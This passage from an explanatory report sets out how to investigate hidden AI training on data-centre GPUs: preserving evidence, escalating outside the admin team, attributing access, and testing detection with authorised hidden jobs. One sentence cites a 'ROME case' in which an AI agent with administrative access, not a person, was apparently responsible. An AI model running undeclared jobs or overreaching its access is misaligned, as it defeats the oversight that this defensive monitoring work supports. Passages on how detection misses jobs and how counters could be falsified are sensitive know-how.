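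| Tuesday 08:15 | Someone changes the 16 ledger entries from "idle" to "under repair" |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Two inspectors go to the racks |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The inspectors finish copying the evidence and stop the job |

Before anybody is questioned, the custodians should save the servers' raw readings from a day before the first flag onward, along with the ledger and the switch, login and door records. Waiting can mean losing data. Bidollahkhani and colleagues found 69 GPU incidents in the Göttingen centre's log but had obtained complete monitoring archives for only 15. They were studying faults up to a year old, and an investigator who started late could have the same problem.

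The analyst should also record when the event happened and when someone noticed it. The Göttingen log gave only a date for each incident, and a failure on a Saturday could appear under Monday. The researchers had to work out the times from changes in the scheduler's records, and discarded incidents they couldn't place.

Shutting down or restarting the servers would destroy evidence, including the list of active programs, the open connections and the contents of GPU memory. But if the job keeps running, it might finish, and someone could copy the model elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to block the servers' traffic to the rest of the cluster and the outside world while leaving the links between the 16 servers open. This may alert the administrator, so the custodians should save their records first.

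The analyst should report the mismatch to someone outside the team through the reporting line agreed beforehand, such as internal audit, and copy an outside evaluator. The analyst shouldn't open an ordinary support ticket, because the administrators can read those. No particular person is a suspect yet, but the mismatch between counters and meters suggests that someone used host access, so nobody with host access to the 16 servers should help run the investigation.

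**Inspecting the servers** takes two people from different reporting lines. They check the serial numbers against the ledger and clamp a portable meter onto a cable to confirm the rack reading. An engineer who has never administered these servers then copies the memory and the list of running programs, then the disks, and records a hash of each copy. The engineer should also read the disk copies on a separate machine, because an altered operating system might show a false list of running programs.

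**Identifying who had access** starts with a list of everyone who could log in to the servers, their hypervisor or their management controllers. Investigators compare that list with the login records, door records and shift rota. Clock alignment matters because if the shift changed at 22:00 and one log was ten minutes out, investigators could suspect the wrong person. The 08:15 edit to the ledger is a useful lead because internal audit's copy still lists the servers as idle and the ledger software recorded which account made the change.

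### What each conclusion needs

An investigation like this can support three separate conclusions, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

| Conclusion | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared work ran | Rack meters far above idle, with no job, test or repair to explain them | Someone forgot to record a legitimate test |
| It was training | A training program, weights that differ from the starting model, and a re-run that reproduces them | Someone copied the files from an approved job |
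| This person did it | Personal logins, door records, messages or an admission | Stolen or shared credentials, or an order from someone else |

Kimpson's results show why the first two differ. Hidden training, openly run training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 on the signature check, so a higher score wasn't better evidence of training. On undeclared non-AI work, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier trained to recognise AI training raised no alarm. Using both would help an investigator tell training from other work such as cryptocurrency mining.

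Neither power draw nor GPU records can prove that anyone produced a new model. The signature check flagged every window of a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update. To prove that a new model was produced, investigators need the changed weights, or at least saved copies from partway through the job. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

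Proof of who was responsible comes almost entirely from access records and what people tell investigators. In the NSF mining case, the account owner admitted it. No human was responsible in the ROME case, so if an organisation gives AI agents administrative access, investigators also have to consider whether an agent was responsible.

Suppose the login records for the imagined case show that someone started the job from an administrator account shared by three people, and that someone changed the ledger from the personal account of one of the three. If the disks hold the training program and new weights, the investigators can conclude that undeclared training ran for 16 hours and used 2,048 GPU-hours, and that someone used the personal account to falsify the ledger. Without more evidence they shouldn't conclude that the account's owner started the training, since that person might have been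 covering for a colleague or had their password stolen. The organisation would have good reason to abolish the shared account.

### Testing with authorised hidden jobs

The 16 servers are a fairly easy case, because the job was large and the machines should have been idle. An organisation can find out how the routine handles harder cases by hiding jobs on purpose. A hidden job tests the whole process, including whether an analyst accepts a bad excuse, while a positive control tests one instrument.

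The procedure could work like this:

1. The head of internal audit, or someone else outside the infrastructure team, approves the test and writes a sealed entry with the GPUs, times, size and disguise.
2. The approver adds a random number to the entry and gives its hash to the custodian before the job starts. Nobody can later pass off a real hidden job as a test, and nobody can work out the entry from the hash.
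3. A tester with the same access as the insider in question runs the job, using a small public model and public data.
4. The analysts investigate as usual. The approver stops them before they accuse or interview anyone, or at an agreed deadline if they have found nothing.
5. The approver opens the entry, and the ledger counts the GPU-hours as an approved test.

The tests should concentrate on jobs the routine is likely to miss, such as small jobs during approved hours, jobs on servers listed as under repair, and light fine-tuning mixed with other work. Testers with host access should also try to falsify the counters.

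A good run of results proves less than it seems to. If the routine misses a share m of such jobs, the chance that it catches all n tests is:

Chance of catching every test = (1 − m)^n

A routine that misses 14% of test jobs still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. An organisation that caught all 20 therefore couldn't confidently claim a miss rate much below 14%. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% with the same confidence would take 59 tests, all successful, which is more than a year's worth at one a week. Each kind of job would need that many tests of its own, because catching large jobs on idle servers doesn't show that the routine can catch small ones inside approved work.

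When the routine misses a test, the log should record:

- **Where it failed.** Perhaps no instrument registered the job, its score fell below the threshold, the persistence or ranking rule dropped it, or an analyst explained it away.
- **What the job was.** This includes its GPU-hours, duration, location and disguise.
- **The state of the system.** Investigators need the raw readings, scores, thresholds and clock offsets from that time.
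- **What changed afterwards.** The entry should give the fix, the result of repeating the test, and the effect on false alarms.

The last two results should be read together, because a lower threshold might catch the repeated test but also add hundreds of false flags a day. After any fix, the team should run the corrected comparison on stored readings from previous months, because a real hidden job might have escaped detection in the same way. The custodian should restrict access to the log, since a list of jobs that the routine missed would be very useful to an insider planning a hidden job.
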